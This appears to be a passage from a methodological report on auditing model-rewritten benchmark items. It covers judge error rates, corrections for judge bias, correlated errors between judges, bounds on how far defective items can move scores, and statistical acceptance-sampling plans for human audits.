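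Comparing acceptance rates is even less informative. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that make other models answer wrongly. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 87.46% of its paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions as having the same meaning. Two other judge models accepted 83.72% and 85.82%, and people accepted 83% in a sample covering 100 questions. Despite these similar rates, DeepSeek-V3 could have made many mistakes. If 83% of the paraphrases were sound and it never rejected a sound one, it must have accepted about 26% of the defective ones. If it rejected 5% of the sound ones, that figure rises to about 51%.

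DeepSeek-V3 had also judged the paraphrases during training, and those it rejected earned no reward, so the rewriter may have learned to satisfy this particular judge. The lower acceptance rates of the other judges and the human annotators fit that explanation, though the differences are small.

### Correcting the judge's count

Someone who knows a judge's two error rates can work backwards from its acceptance rate to the true share of sound outputs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of sound outputs, s the judge's sensitivity, α its false-acceptance rate and q the share of all outputs that it accepts. The accepted outputs consist of sound ones and defective ones:

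> q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Subtracting α from both sides gives q − α = θ(s − α), and therefore:

> θ = (q − α) / (s − α)

For the 2,000 outputs, the formula gives (0.9365 − 0.30) / (0.97 − 0.30) = 0.95, which is the correct share. The formula fails if s equals α, because the judge then accepts sound and defective outputs at the same rate and its verdicts contain no information.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of both rates. If the benchmark maker believed that the sensitivity was 0.99 instead of 0.97, the same acceptance rate would imply that 7.8% of outputs were defective. A sensitivity of 0.95 would imply 2.1%. Using a false-acceptance rate of 0.20 instead of 0.30 has a smaller effect, giving 4.4%. Sensitivity matters more here because the batch contains 19 times as many sound outputs as defective ones.

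To estimate the two rates, people label some outputs as sound or defective and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The labelled outputs have to resemble the rest of the batch. If most of the labelled defects are changed numbers but most defects in the rest of the batch are missing conditions, a judge that is good at spotting only changed numbers will seem to catch a larger share of defects than it does. The labels also have to be correct. If an annotator and the judge both fail to notice that "rigid" is missing from a summary, the annotator will label the summary sound, and the judge's false-acceptance rate will look too low.

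### When does a judge save human work?

Since people must label outputs to measure the judge's error rates, they could instead label a random sample of the batch and estimate its defect rate directly. Choi and colleagues worked out which approach needs fewer labels. Their label-efficiency ratio, η, is the number of labels that a direct random audit needs, divided by the number needed to measure the judge's error rates, when both approaches are equally precise:

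> η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]²

If η is above 1, the judge saves labels. The difference s − α measures how well the judge separates sound outputs from defective ones, so a larger difference raises the ratio. The denominator reflects the uncertainty in the two estimated rates.

For the judge in the table, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.67² ≈ 0.0213 and the denominator is about 0.0342, so η is about 0.6. Using this judge would take about 1.6 times as many human labels as doing without it. To estimate the defect rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, people would need to label about 211 random outputs without the judge, or about 339 with it, to measure its error rates.

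This comparison still favors the judge, because the formula assumes that the judge reads an unlimited number of outputs and that people can label the best possible mix of sound and defective ones. That mix would need about 42 defective outputs among the 339. At a defect rate of 5%, people would have to read about 840 random outputs to find them, and those 840 labels would give a much more precise direct estimate than the judge could. A benchmark maker could create defects deliberately, such as by deleting conditions from sound summaries, but the judge might catch these more or less often than a rewriter's own mistakes.

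Choi and colleagues calculated the ratio for real models, using the benchmarks' answer keys in place of human labels. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and the other seven checked each model's answers, giving 56 pairings of a tested model with a verifier. The verifier saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The ratio was above 1 in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images.

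The most efficient pairing was GPT-5.5 checking the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 checking GPT-5.5 had a ratio of only 0.25, although its verdicts were right 84% of the time. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5, acting as verifier, accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of wrong ones.

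The six efficient pairings don't always save money either, because the judge's verdicts aren't free. Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before using the judge is cheaper. This threshold ranged from about $0.09 for the best pairing to $21.55 for one that was barely efficient.

The study tested judges of multiple-choice answers, not of paraphrases, summaries or leaks. The two formulas also apply to those other tasks, because they require only a yes-or-no verdict and the two error rates, but the count of 6 in 56 is specific to multiple-choice answers. A judge of paraphrases could have better error rates, because comparing two versions of a stem may be easier than checking an answer, which more or less requires solving the question.

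But defects in rewritten items are often much rarer than wrong answers, which makes a judge less efficient. With the same error rates, the judge in the table would have a ratio of about 1.1 if half the outputs were defective. If 5% were defective, raising its sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.99 could bring the ratio to 1.6, while cutting its false-acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.10 would bring it only to 1.1.

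A judge that measures the defect rate poorly can still be good at reducing it when used as a filter, because the priorities are then reversed. The lower false-acceptance rate would cut the number of defective outputs that get through from 30 to 10, while the higher sensitivity would leave it at 30.

### How researchers validated leakage judges

Cheng and colleagues report the most favourable result for a leakage judge. They gave a DeepSeek model the correct answer and a chain of thought split into ten segments, and asked it for the earliest segment that explicitly stated the complete answer. They checked 50 of its verdicts on MMLU-Pro and 50 on ZebraLogic, and agreed with all 100. They had agreed with only 42 of 50 labels that the same model assigned to the kind of help a partial chain of thought gave.

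The model did better when it only had to find a statement than when it had to interpret the text. For the gas item, a judge can answer "Does the text state that the pressure is 2 atm?" by finding a statement, but it has to interpret the text to answer "Does the text leave the solver enough to work out?" A judge validated on the first question may not answer the second as well. A perfect score on 50 examples is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would still get every example right in about 8% of such tests.

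Roytburg and colleagues got a less reassuring result. For GPQA and the LSAT, they had a small Gemma model read one sentence at a time, with the preceding context but not the correct answer, and report which option, if any, the sentence gave as the answer. Of 105 sentences that they labelled by hand, 28 gave an answer. The model missed a quarter of these leaks, finding 21, and wrongly flagged about 10 other sentences, so about a third of its flags were wrong.

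Only seven of the 28 sentences came from GPQA, so one more miss would have lowered the judge's detection rate there by 14 percentage points. Removing the detected leaks also changed the ranking of models most on GPQA, so uncertainty about the judge's error rates matters more there.

The two studies gave their judges different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A chain often repeats its answer, so a judge that reads the whole chain can miss one statement of it and still notice another nearby. A judge that reads single sentences can't make up for a miss this way. The studies also used different models, so the results don't show how much each factor contributed.

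Agreement can also be high because the hard cases never reach the judge. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), a program first searched for the digits of the final answer, and only messages that contained them went to the judge, so a leak expressed only in words would be missed. The researchers revised the judge's prompts until its verdicts matched those of two annotators, and reported kappas of 0.88 and 0.81 on 30 examples for each of two judges. Thirty examples are few, and if the researchers used the same ones to revise the prompts, the kappas are probably too high.

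A judge can also miss leaks because its instructions exclude them. Labiad and colleagues told their judge not to solve the problem, to pass "partial setups", and to flag a hint only if it stated the final answer or an equivalent value. A judge that followed these rules would pass a hint such as "the pressure doubles". The rules suited their purpose, since they wanted hints that help, but their 0.44% leak rate counts only stated answers.

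### When judges share blind spots

A rewriter's mistakes often come from a misunderstanding that a similar judge may share. Suppose a rewriter drops "rigid" from a question stem because it treats all sealed containers as having a fixed volume. A judge that does the same will rate the original and rewritten stems as equivalent. It may catch 70% of defects overall and still miss nearly every defect of this kind.

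*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, describes this risk for models from the same family. A GPT-based judge may give high scores to flawed clinical text written by a GPT model because neither model recognises the errors. The review also reports that model judges are unreliable at finding invented facts in summaries of clinical documents. Faghih and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write their paraphrases and to judge them, although a separate program also checked the meaning.

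Choosing a judge from another company may help, but the judge may still share some of the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. It also found more overlap among accurate models, so the best judges may be the most likely to make the same errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap for judges that choose the better of two responses. They used five open models with two prompts each, which made ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.206, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

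> effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The newer models were more accurate and shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six leading models the researchers tested, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

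Correlated mistakes can make a second judge much less useful. Suppose two judges each accept 30% of defective outputs, and the pipeline keeps an output only if both accept it. If their mistakes were independent, 9% of the defective outputs would get through (0.30²). With a correlation of 0.56 between their mistakes, about 21% would (0.09 + 0.56 × 0.30 × 0.70). Hossain and colleagues studied preferences, so the correlation may be different for judges of paraphrases or leaks.

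Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the main dataset, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which mistakes the judges share.

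Faghih and colleagues tried a second judge on their GSM8K paraphrases. Requiring its approval raised people's agreement with the pipeline from 92.4% of the pairs they checked to about 97.7%. It also reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini. If people had objected to only about 8% of the original paraphrases, most of those GPT-5.4-mini removed must have been sound. The study's main findings stayed the same under the stricter filters.

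Judges may also share errors because the rule they follow is unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic judge and found that the two were often wrong about the same texts, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's more capable models. It lists possible causes including similar training and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. If an audit's rules don't say whether a summary may add true background facts, several judges may allow them for that reason alone. Rewriting the rule would then help more than adding a judge.

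### What judges do well

A model judge can read every output, which people rarely can, so it can find rare defects that a small sample would probably miss. Balepur and colleagues used a judge to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 writing rules, which comes to up to 228,000 verdicts. Their human annotators supplied about 3,400 labels for the same rules.

Model judges also work well for faults that anyone would notice on reading the text, such as a rewording that stops mid-sentence or a summary that leaves out the question. For these faults, it matters little if the judge and the model that wrote the text misunderstand the same physics.

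Judges are most useful for directing people to suspicious outputs. In the batch of 2,000, the judge rejects 127 outputs, of which 70 are defective. Someone who read those 127 would find the 70 defects and could rescue the 57 sound outputs. Someone who read 127 outputs at random would find only about six defects. Reading only the rejected outputs would still miss the other 30 defects, because the judge accepted them.

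Balepur and colleagues use their judges to flag items for people to review. They advise against relying on the judges alone to find and fix faults, especially without any human involvement.

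## How far can defective items move a score?

In the batch of 2,000, the judge cut the share of defective outputs from 5% to about 1.6%. Whether that is low enough depends on the size of the effect a researcher wants to report.

### The basic bound

Suppose a benchmark has N items, each marked right or wrong, and a share q of them became defective when a model transformed them. Now imagine replacing every defective version with a sound one and testing the model again. Apart from random variation, the results on the other items stay the same. The mark on each replaced item can change by at most one, which moves the average by at most 1/N. There are qN such items, so together they can move it by at most q:

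> |measured change − change with sound items| ≤ q

If 10 of 200 items are defective, the measured change can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, whatever the mix of defects.

The bound is a simple case of Horowitz and Manski's 1995 result. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they showed how to bound an average when a known share of the data is bad. One of their two cases allows the errors to depend on the data. This case is needed for benchmarks because long or difficult questions may be the easiest to damage.

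### Leaks and spoiled items

Knowing the type of defect gives a tighter limit on how far the score can move. An item that leaks its answer can raise the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, and a spoiled item, where something the solver needs is missing or changed, can lower the score only if the model would otherwise have got it right.

> Most that leaks can add = share of leaks × error rate on those items
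>
> Most that spoiled items can remove = share of spoiled items × accuracy on those items

If a model's accuracy is 75%, leaks in 6% of items can raise its score by about 1.5 points, and spoiling 6% of items can lower it by about 4.5. These figures assume defects are spread evenly across easy and hard questions. A researcher who doesn't know the model's accuracy on the affected items should use the basic bound, which also covers spoiled items that happen to help the model.

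Leaks and spoiled items can cancel out even when one type is much more common. For a model with 75% accuracy, it takes about three leaks to offset one spoiled item. If GPQA Diamond had 24 leaks and 8 spoiled questions, the model would gain about six correct answers from the leaks and lose about six to the spoiled questions, so its score would stay about the same even with 16% of the benchmark defective.

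*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that marking errors cancelled out on a similar scale in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that an earlier image model had repeatedly failed to classify. The faults were wrong labels rather than bad rewording, but they affect scores in the same way. Guo re-scored 4,767 of the pictures, accepting only objects that human annotators had found in them. The best model's accuracy rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, but roughly 18% of its marks changed, because 26% of its wrong answers were re-marked as right and 13% of its right answers were re-marked as wrong.

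### The fall on GPQA Diamond

When GPT-4o shortened the GPQA Diamond questions, o3-mini's score fell by 11 points, or about 22 of the 198 questions. Twenty-two faulty summaries could have caused the whole fall if o3-mini got all 22 questions wrong but would have answered them correctly from sound summaries. The earlier estimate of 30 to 45 is higher because it was for faulty summaries spread at random, some of which would affect questions that o3-mini would have missed anyway.

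GPT-4o-mini's results provide a rough check. Thirty randomly placed summaries that always led to a wrong answer would have lowered its score by about 6 points, and 45 that left it guessing among four options would have lowered it by about 3.6. Its score barely changed, which fits the second case better, but neither drop would be clearly distinguishable from chance on 198 questions.

### How many defects can a result tolerate?

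Suppose a model's accuracy drops by five points after paraphrasing. If an audit shows that at most 3% of the paraphrases are defective, sound paraphrases would still have produced a drop of at least two points. The drop could have been as large as eight points if the defective paraphrases gave away the answer and so hid part of it.

If the audit can only show that at most 6% of the items are defective, defects may account for the whole 5-point drop. The tighter limit, which takes the model's accuracy into account, is only slightly lower. For a model with 80% accuracy, spoiling 6% of the items would remove up to 4.8 points. Defects could also explain the remaining 0.2 points if they fell on slightly easier questions than average.

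The tolerable defect rate therefore follows from the claim:

> Tolerable defect rate = measured change − smallest change that would support the claim

The researcher in this example can claim a true drop of at least three points if no more than 2% of the items are defective, and can claim that there was some drop if fewer than 5% are.

A standard limit on defective items, such as 5%, would be too strict for some studies and too lax for others. The 23.3-point gain that Majurski and Matuszek measured on Humanity's Last Exam would still be at least 13.3 points if 10% of the rewrites were defective. But a defect rate of 2.21% could account for all of GPT-5-mini's 2.21-point drop on the reworded MMLU questions.

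The score difference also has its own sampling error, because another set of questions, or another attempt at the same ones, would give a slightly different result. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models question by question on many benchmarks. The standard error of the difference was usually close to that of a single score:

> Standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy

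For o3-mini on GPQA Diamond, this gives a standard error of 3.1 points, or a 95% margin of about 6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain an 11-point fall. For the invented five-point drop, with 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, the margin is about 2.5 points. A cautious researcher would subtract both this margin and the 3 points for defects, which would leave none of the drop. The rule may overstate the noise here, since one model's answers to two wordings of a question should differ less than two models' answers do.

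More testing reduces sampling error but not the error from defective items. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant when each answers every problem once, but only by 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged. A 6% defect rate can move a score by six points whether the benchmark has 100 items or 100,000.

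### Comparing models with each other

In practice, defects change the differences between models' scores, because leaks fix more errors for weak models and spoiled items remove more correct answers from strong ones. The table shows the effect on two hypothetical models when a random 10% of the items are defective, assuming that models always get leaked items right and spoiled items wrong.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
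|---|---|---|---|
| No defects | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 10% leaks | 82% | 64% | 18 points |
| 10% spoiled | 72% | 54% | 18 points |

The scores move by 2 to 8 points, but the gap shrinks by only 2 and the order stays the same. In general, either type of defect multiplies the gap by 1 − q.

Real rankings are often similarly stable. Lunardi and colleagues ranked their models before and after paraphrasing, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. When Zhai and colleagues repaired Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%, but the seven models in their main results table kept the same order.

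Their results also show that defects don't affect all models alike. The gap between Gemini and DeepSeek narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8 after the repairs, although by the simple calculation above, repairing spoiled items should widen the gaps between models. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found a similar pattern among 34 image classifiers. Their ranking changed drastically on the images with corrected labels, but removing mislabelled images left one standard ranking of the models unchanged.

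Models with close scores are the most likely to change rank when defective items are removed. Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on 12 benchmarks, then ranked them again without the items that broke two or more writing rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of random items changed the ranking less. Only 1.3 points had separated the top three models, so even a defect rate of 1% or 2% could have changed their order.

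A leak helps weak models more than strong ones only if it is easy to use. *Graders should cheat* (2025) tested two models with a series of hints that did not state the answer. The gap between their scores first widened, then almost closed once they had every hint. In another comparison, GPT-4o did at least as well as Gemini Pro without hints, but it gained so little from the hints that even the smaller Gemini Flash ended more than 30 points ahead.

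*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a related pattern for models that could solve almost none of the problems unaided. On AIME, ranking the models by one hinted attempt per problem came closest to their true ranking at a hint level of 0.7, and was much less accurate with the full hint (level 1). On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking kept improving up to the full hint, presumably because the models still had some of the work to do even then.

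Subtle cues can favour the strongest models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5, seeing only the answer options, got 20.4% of the remaining ones right. GPT-5.6, also seeing only the options, got 51.5% of them right. A leak such as "the new pressure is 2 atm" helps any model that can copy, but a hint in the grammar or the choice of distractors may help only a model good enough to notice it.

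### Repairing, dropping and re-scoring

After an audit finds defects, a researcher can repair the defective items, drop them, report a second score for the items that passed, or report a range. If people read only a sample, fixing the defects they found leaves those in the rest of the batch, so the researcher has to correct the prompt or the rewriter, then regenerate the batch and audit it again.

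Repairing defective items keeps the benchmark's size and range of subjects, but it can introduce hints or new faults, so the repaired items need the same checks as the originals. Repairing only the questions that a model got wrong fixes spoiled items but leaves the leaks, which pushes the score up. Old and new scores aren't comparable, so every model has to be tested again on the repaired version.

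Real faults can move a score by much less than the bound allows. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty items, scores rose by 30 to 40 points on those items and by about 8 to 11 points on the full set. These figures imply that the repaired items made up roughly a quarter of the set, so the bound would have allowed a change of about 25 points.

Dropping defective items is quicker, but it changes what the benchmark measures if those items were unusually hard. Suppose a model answers 149 of the 198 original GPQA Diamond questions correctly, or 75%. An auditor then rejects the summaries of 20 long, difficult questions, only 8 of which the model had answered correctly in their original form. On the remaining 178 questions, the model's original score is 141 correct, or 79%. If it scores 75% on the 178 accepted summaries, a researcher who compares that with the original 75% would conclude that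 summarising did no harm, when it lowered the score by four points. The researcher has to compare both versions on the same 178 questions, and that comparison still doesn't show how summarising affects the difficult questions that were dropped.

The comparison by Majurski and Matuszek needs the same precaution, since the questions that survived their judge's filter may be easier than average.

Dropping items can also change the mix of subjects. Among the Humanity's Last Exam items that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, over 92% of the mathematics and biology questions had valid wording. In engineering and the humanities, 22–27% did, mostly because the experts couldn't decide about the rest. Deleting every doubtful item would have tilted the benchmark towards subjects that are easy to verify. The researchers instead kept the uncertain items as a separate set, with notes on what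 was uncertain and what expertise would settle it.

When every model fails an item, that is a good reason to read it but not enough reason to delete it. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images and found 695 that none answered correctly. Manual checks confirmed defects in only 27.8% of these, so deleting all 695 would have removed mostly questions with no confirmed fault. By contrast, Guo examined ImageNet pictures that 66 classifiers had all got wrong and found that 61% had a wrong label.

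**Re-scoring** keeps the score on the full set and adds a second score for the items that passed review. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, withheld 21 of its 380 questions from scoring after an audit of 40 questions chosen for their extreme results. It marked 2 for removal and 19 for possible return after revision. Reporting both scores, as Singh and colleagues did for their copied questions, lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the doubtful items.

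A difference between the two scores doesn't measure the damage done by defects, because the items that passed may be easier. Models scored between 1.58 and 6.58 points higher on the 420 most trusted items of *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a set of engineering calculations, than on a version with 810 items, including unrepaired ones, but some of that gain may come from easier questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) raises this objection to the changed rankings that Balepur and colleagues found. Removing random items shows that the change isn't due to having fewer questions, but the filtered set may still differ in content and difficulty. Repairing the defective items instead of removing them, and testing every model on both versions, would give stronger evidence.

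**Reporting a range** requires no assumption about how hard the defective items are. Suppose the model from the GPQA Diamond example, which answered 149 of the 198 original questions correctly, is tested on a new set of summaries. An auditor reads them all and finds 12 defective, and the model answers 130 of the other 186 correctly. With sound versions of the 12, it would have scored between 130 and 142 out of 198. Summarising therefore lowered its score by between 3.5 and 9.6 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error.

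If the original questions also have defects, the range gets wider. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives Horowitz and Manski's limits for a difference between two conditions, and the distance between those limits is the sum of the two defect rates. If 3% of the originals and 6% of the summaries were unusable, the range would be nine percentage points wide.

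A researcher who has read only a sample of the items doesn't know which of the others are defective, so the range is the measured change plus or minus the highest defect rate the audit can't rule out.

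## How many outputs must a person read?

An auditor who reads a sample can rule out defect rates above some limit, but can't tell exactly how many defects the whole batch contains. The limit depends on how many outputs the auditor reads and how many defects they find. Batch size matters only when the batch is small. The calculations assume that the sample is random, defects occur independently, and readers make no mistakes.

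### What a sample can rule out

Suppose the auditor reads n outputs from a large batch and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the batch is defective, one random output is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a defect rate of 10%, 20 outputs would all be sound about 12% of the time, so a clean sample of 20 is no great surprise. The 95% upper limit, u, is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

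> (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When u is small, the formula simplifies to u ≈ 3/n, because taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − u) is close to −u. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that the exact formula has the advantage of working at any confidence level. The approximation becomes 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

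If the auditor finds k defects, the same reasoning applies to the chance of finding k or fewer:

> P(at most k defects in n outputs, if the defect rate is u) = 0.05

For one defect, the left side is (1 − u)ⁿ + n × u × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. No simple formula gives u, but a computer finds it quickly. Limits of this type are called exact limits, or Clopper-Pearson limits after the two statisticians who published them in 1934.

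| Outputs read | Upper limit, no defects found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Limits calculated this way are at least as high as the true defect rate in at least 95% of audits, but they do not estimate the most likely rate. A clean sample of 20 may well come from a batch with no defects, but it may also come from a batch where an eighth of the outputs are faulty.

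A researcher who also wants a lower limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 random tasks from a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. The exact 95% interval for the error rate runs from 27.5% to 41.0%, so it is fair to say that about a third of the benchmark's tasks contain errors.

Many introductory textbooks give the formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of defects in the sample. It produces nearly the same interval for those 68 errors but fails when defects are rare. If a sample of 20 outputs has no defects, p̂ and the margin are both 0, which wrongly implies that the whole batch is certain to have none.

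A sample with no defects can still be too small to show that the defect rate is within the allowed limit. For *Audit Without Verification* (2026), one person checked 40 test cases against a rule that allowed at most 5% unintended defects. The reader found none, and the cases passed. But a clean sample of 40 can't rule out a defect rate as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn mathematics problems into small programs that generate new versions and compute the answers. Experts solved 209 of the new versions and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate. Versions from one program can share its faults, so the researchers also counted each of the 149 programs once, which raises the limit to 2.0%. For a set of harder problems, in which the model had changed the calculation itself, experts checked all 2,299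 rather than a sample and accepted only 75.4% at first.

### Acceptance plans

A researcher who already knows the tolerable defect rate mainly needs a decision: use the batch, or correct the rewriter and try again. An acceptance plan is a rule for this, fixed in advance. The auditor reads n outputs and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, took the method from military and factory inspection and applied it to datasets that people have labelled. It requires four choices:

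- the acceptable rate, at which a batch should nearly always pass
- the unacceptable rate, at which a batch should nearly always fail
- the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate
- the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, calls the first of the two rates the acceptable quality level, a term from factory inspection. For a benchmark, the unacceptable rate is the tolerable defect rate that follows from the researcher's claim.

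Suppose the acceptable defect rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 5%, the producer's risk (of rejecting a good batch) is 5% and the consumer's risk (of accepting a bad one) is 10%. If the number of defects allowed, c, stays the same, reading more outputs makes every batch more likely to fail. Each c therefore has a maximum sample size that keeps the producer's risk within 5% and a minimum sample size that keeps the consumer's risk within 10%. Klie and colleagues describe a search that starts at c = 0 and raises c until the minimum is no larger than the maximum.

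| Defects allowed (c) | Largest sample that passes 95% of batches with 1% defects | Smallest sample that fails 90% of batches with 5% defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

The plan is to read 132 outputs from each batch and accept the batch if they contain no more than three defects. With that limit, the sample is large enough to reject the bad batches but still small enough to accept the good ones.

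A simpler plan is to read 59 outputs and reject the batch if any of them has a defect. The auditor reads less than half as much, and a batch with 5% defects is even less likely to pass, but good batches are also more likely to be rejected.

| Plan | Chance of accepting a batch with 5% defects | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1% defects |
|---|---|---|
| Read 59, allow none | 4.8% | 44.7% |
| Read 132, allow 3 | 9.9% | 4.4% |
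| Read 181, allow 4 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Under the first plan, a researcher whose rewriter makes mistakes in 1% of outputs would reject nearly half of its batches and start changing a prompt that works. The plan suits a rewriter that almost never fails, because at a defect rate of 0.1% it rejects only about 6% of batches. Otherwise, reading more outputs is usually worthwhile, and reading 181 keeps both risks below 5%.

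A batch with a defect rate between the two rates may pass or fail. One with 3% defects passes the plan of 132 outputs about 44% of the time. If accepting such a batch would be a serious mistake, the researcher should set the unacceptable rate at 3% and read more outputs.

Passing a plan doesn't make it 90% or 95% likely that a batch is good. If a rewriter always produces 5% defects, every batch that passes has 5% defects. Regenerating until a batch passes makes it more likely that a bad one is accepted. If each batch from this rewriter has a 9.9% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is about 27%. A researcher who regenerates a batch should therefore change the prompt or the rewriter first and report how many batches failed.

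Changing the rule during the audit has a similar effect. Suppose an auditor plans to read 59 outputs and allow no defects, but finds one. The auditor then extends the audit to 93 outputs and allows one defect, then to 124 with two allowed, and then to 153 with three allowed, each time the limit is exceeded. Each of the four plans, used alone, stops about 95% of batches with 5% defects. Moving from one to the next gives the auditor four chances to accept, which raises the chance of accepting such a batch from 4.8% under the first plan to 10.6%.

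### Reading in stages

An auditor can safely stop early or read more outputs if the plan allows for it from the start. In double sampling, the auditor reads a first sample and decides then if the result is clear. One plan by Klie and colleagues, for an acceptable defect rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 5%, begins with 144 outputs. The auditor accepts the batch if at most three are defective and rejects it if more than nine are. If four to nine are defective, the auditor reads another 144 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain at most nine defective outputs in total. The auditor can also stop reading as soon as the tenth defective output appears.

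Sequential sampling allows a decision after every output. The auditor keeps a running score that rises with each defect and falls with each sound output. For rates of 1% and 5%, a defect adds ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.61 and a sound output subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.041. The score has two boundaries:

> Reject when the score reaches ln[(1 − consumer's risk) / producer's risk]
>
> Accept when the score falls to ln[consumer's risk / (1 − producer's risk)]

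With a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. The auditor accepts the batch after 55 outputs with no defects, or after 95 with one defect. The auditor rejects it if a second defect appears within the first 9 outputs or a third within the first 49.

If a batch's defect rate is between 1% and 5%, the score could stay between the boundaries for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size, here 132 outputs, and accepting the batch if there are at most three defects. With this cut-off, the auditor reads an average of 77 outputs when the defect rate is 1% and 62 when it is 5%, whereas the single plan always requires 132.

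The cut-off also changes the risks. In this example, it raises the chance of accepting a batch with 5% defects from 9.9% to about 13%. Klie and colleagues note that the boundaries need adjusting when there is a cut-off. A benchmark maker can calculate or simulate the risks of the final rule and tighten the boundaries until those risks are low enough.

Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can cut the reading by up to half compared with estimating the defect rate to a chosen precision. They also compared sequential and single plans in simulated audits of two datasets with known error rates. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, 2.01% of items had wrong labels. With an acceptable rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 5%, the sequential plan with a cut-off needed 155 readings on average, and the single plan needed 305. In CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences with names marked in them,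 6.42% of sentences had errors. The sequential plan took 98 readings instead of 278 on this dataset, because a clearly bad batch fails quickly.

The saving was smaller when the true rate fell between the two chosen rates. With an acceptable rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 3%, IMDB needed 462 readings instead of 682. Without the cut-off, the sequential plan for rates of 2% and 5% needed 620 readings of IMDB, about twice as many as the single plan.

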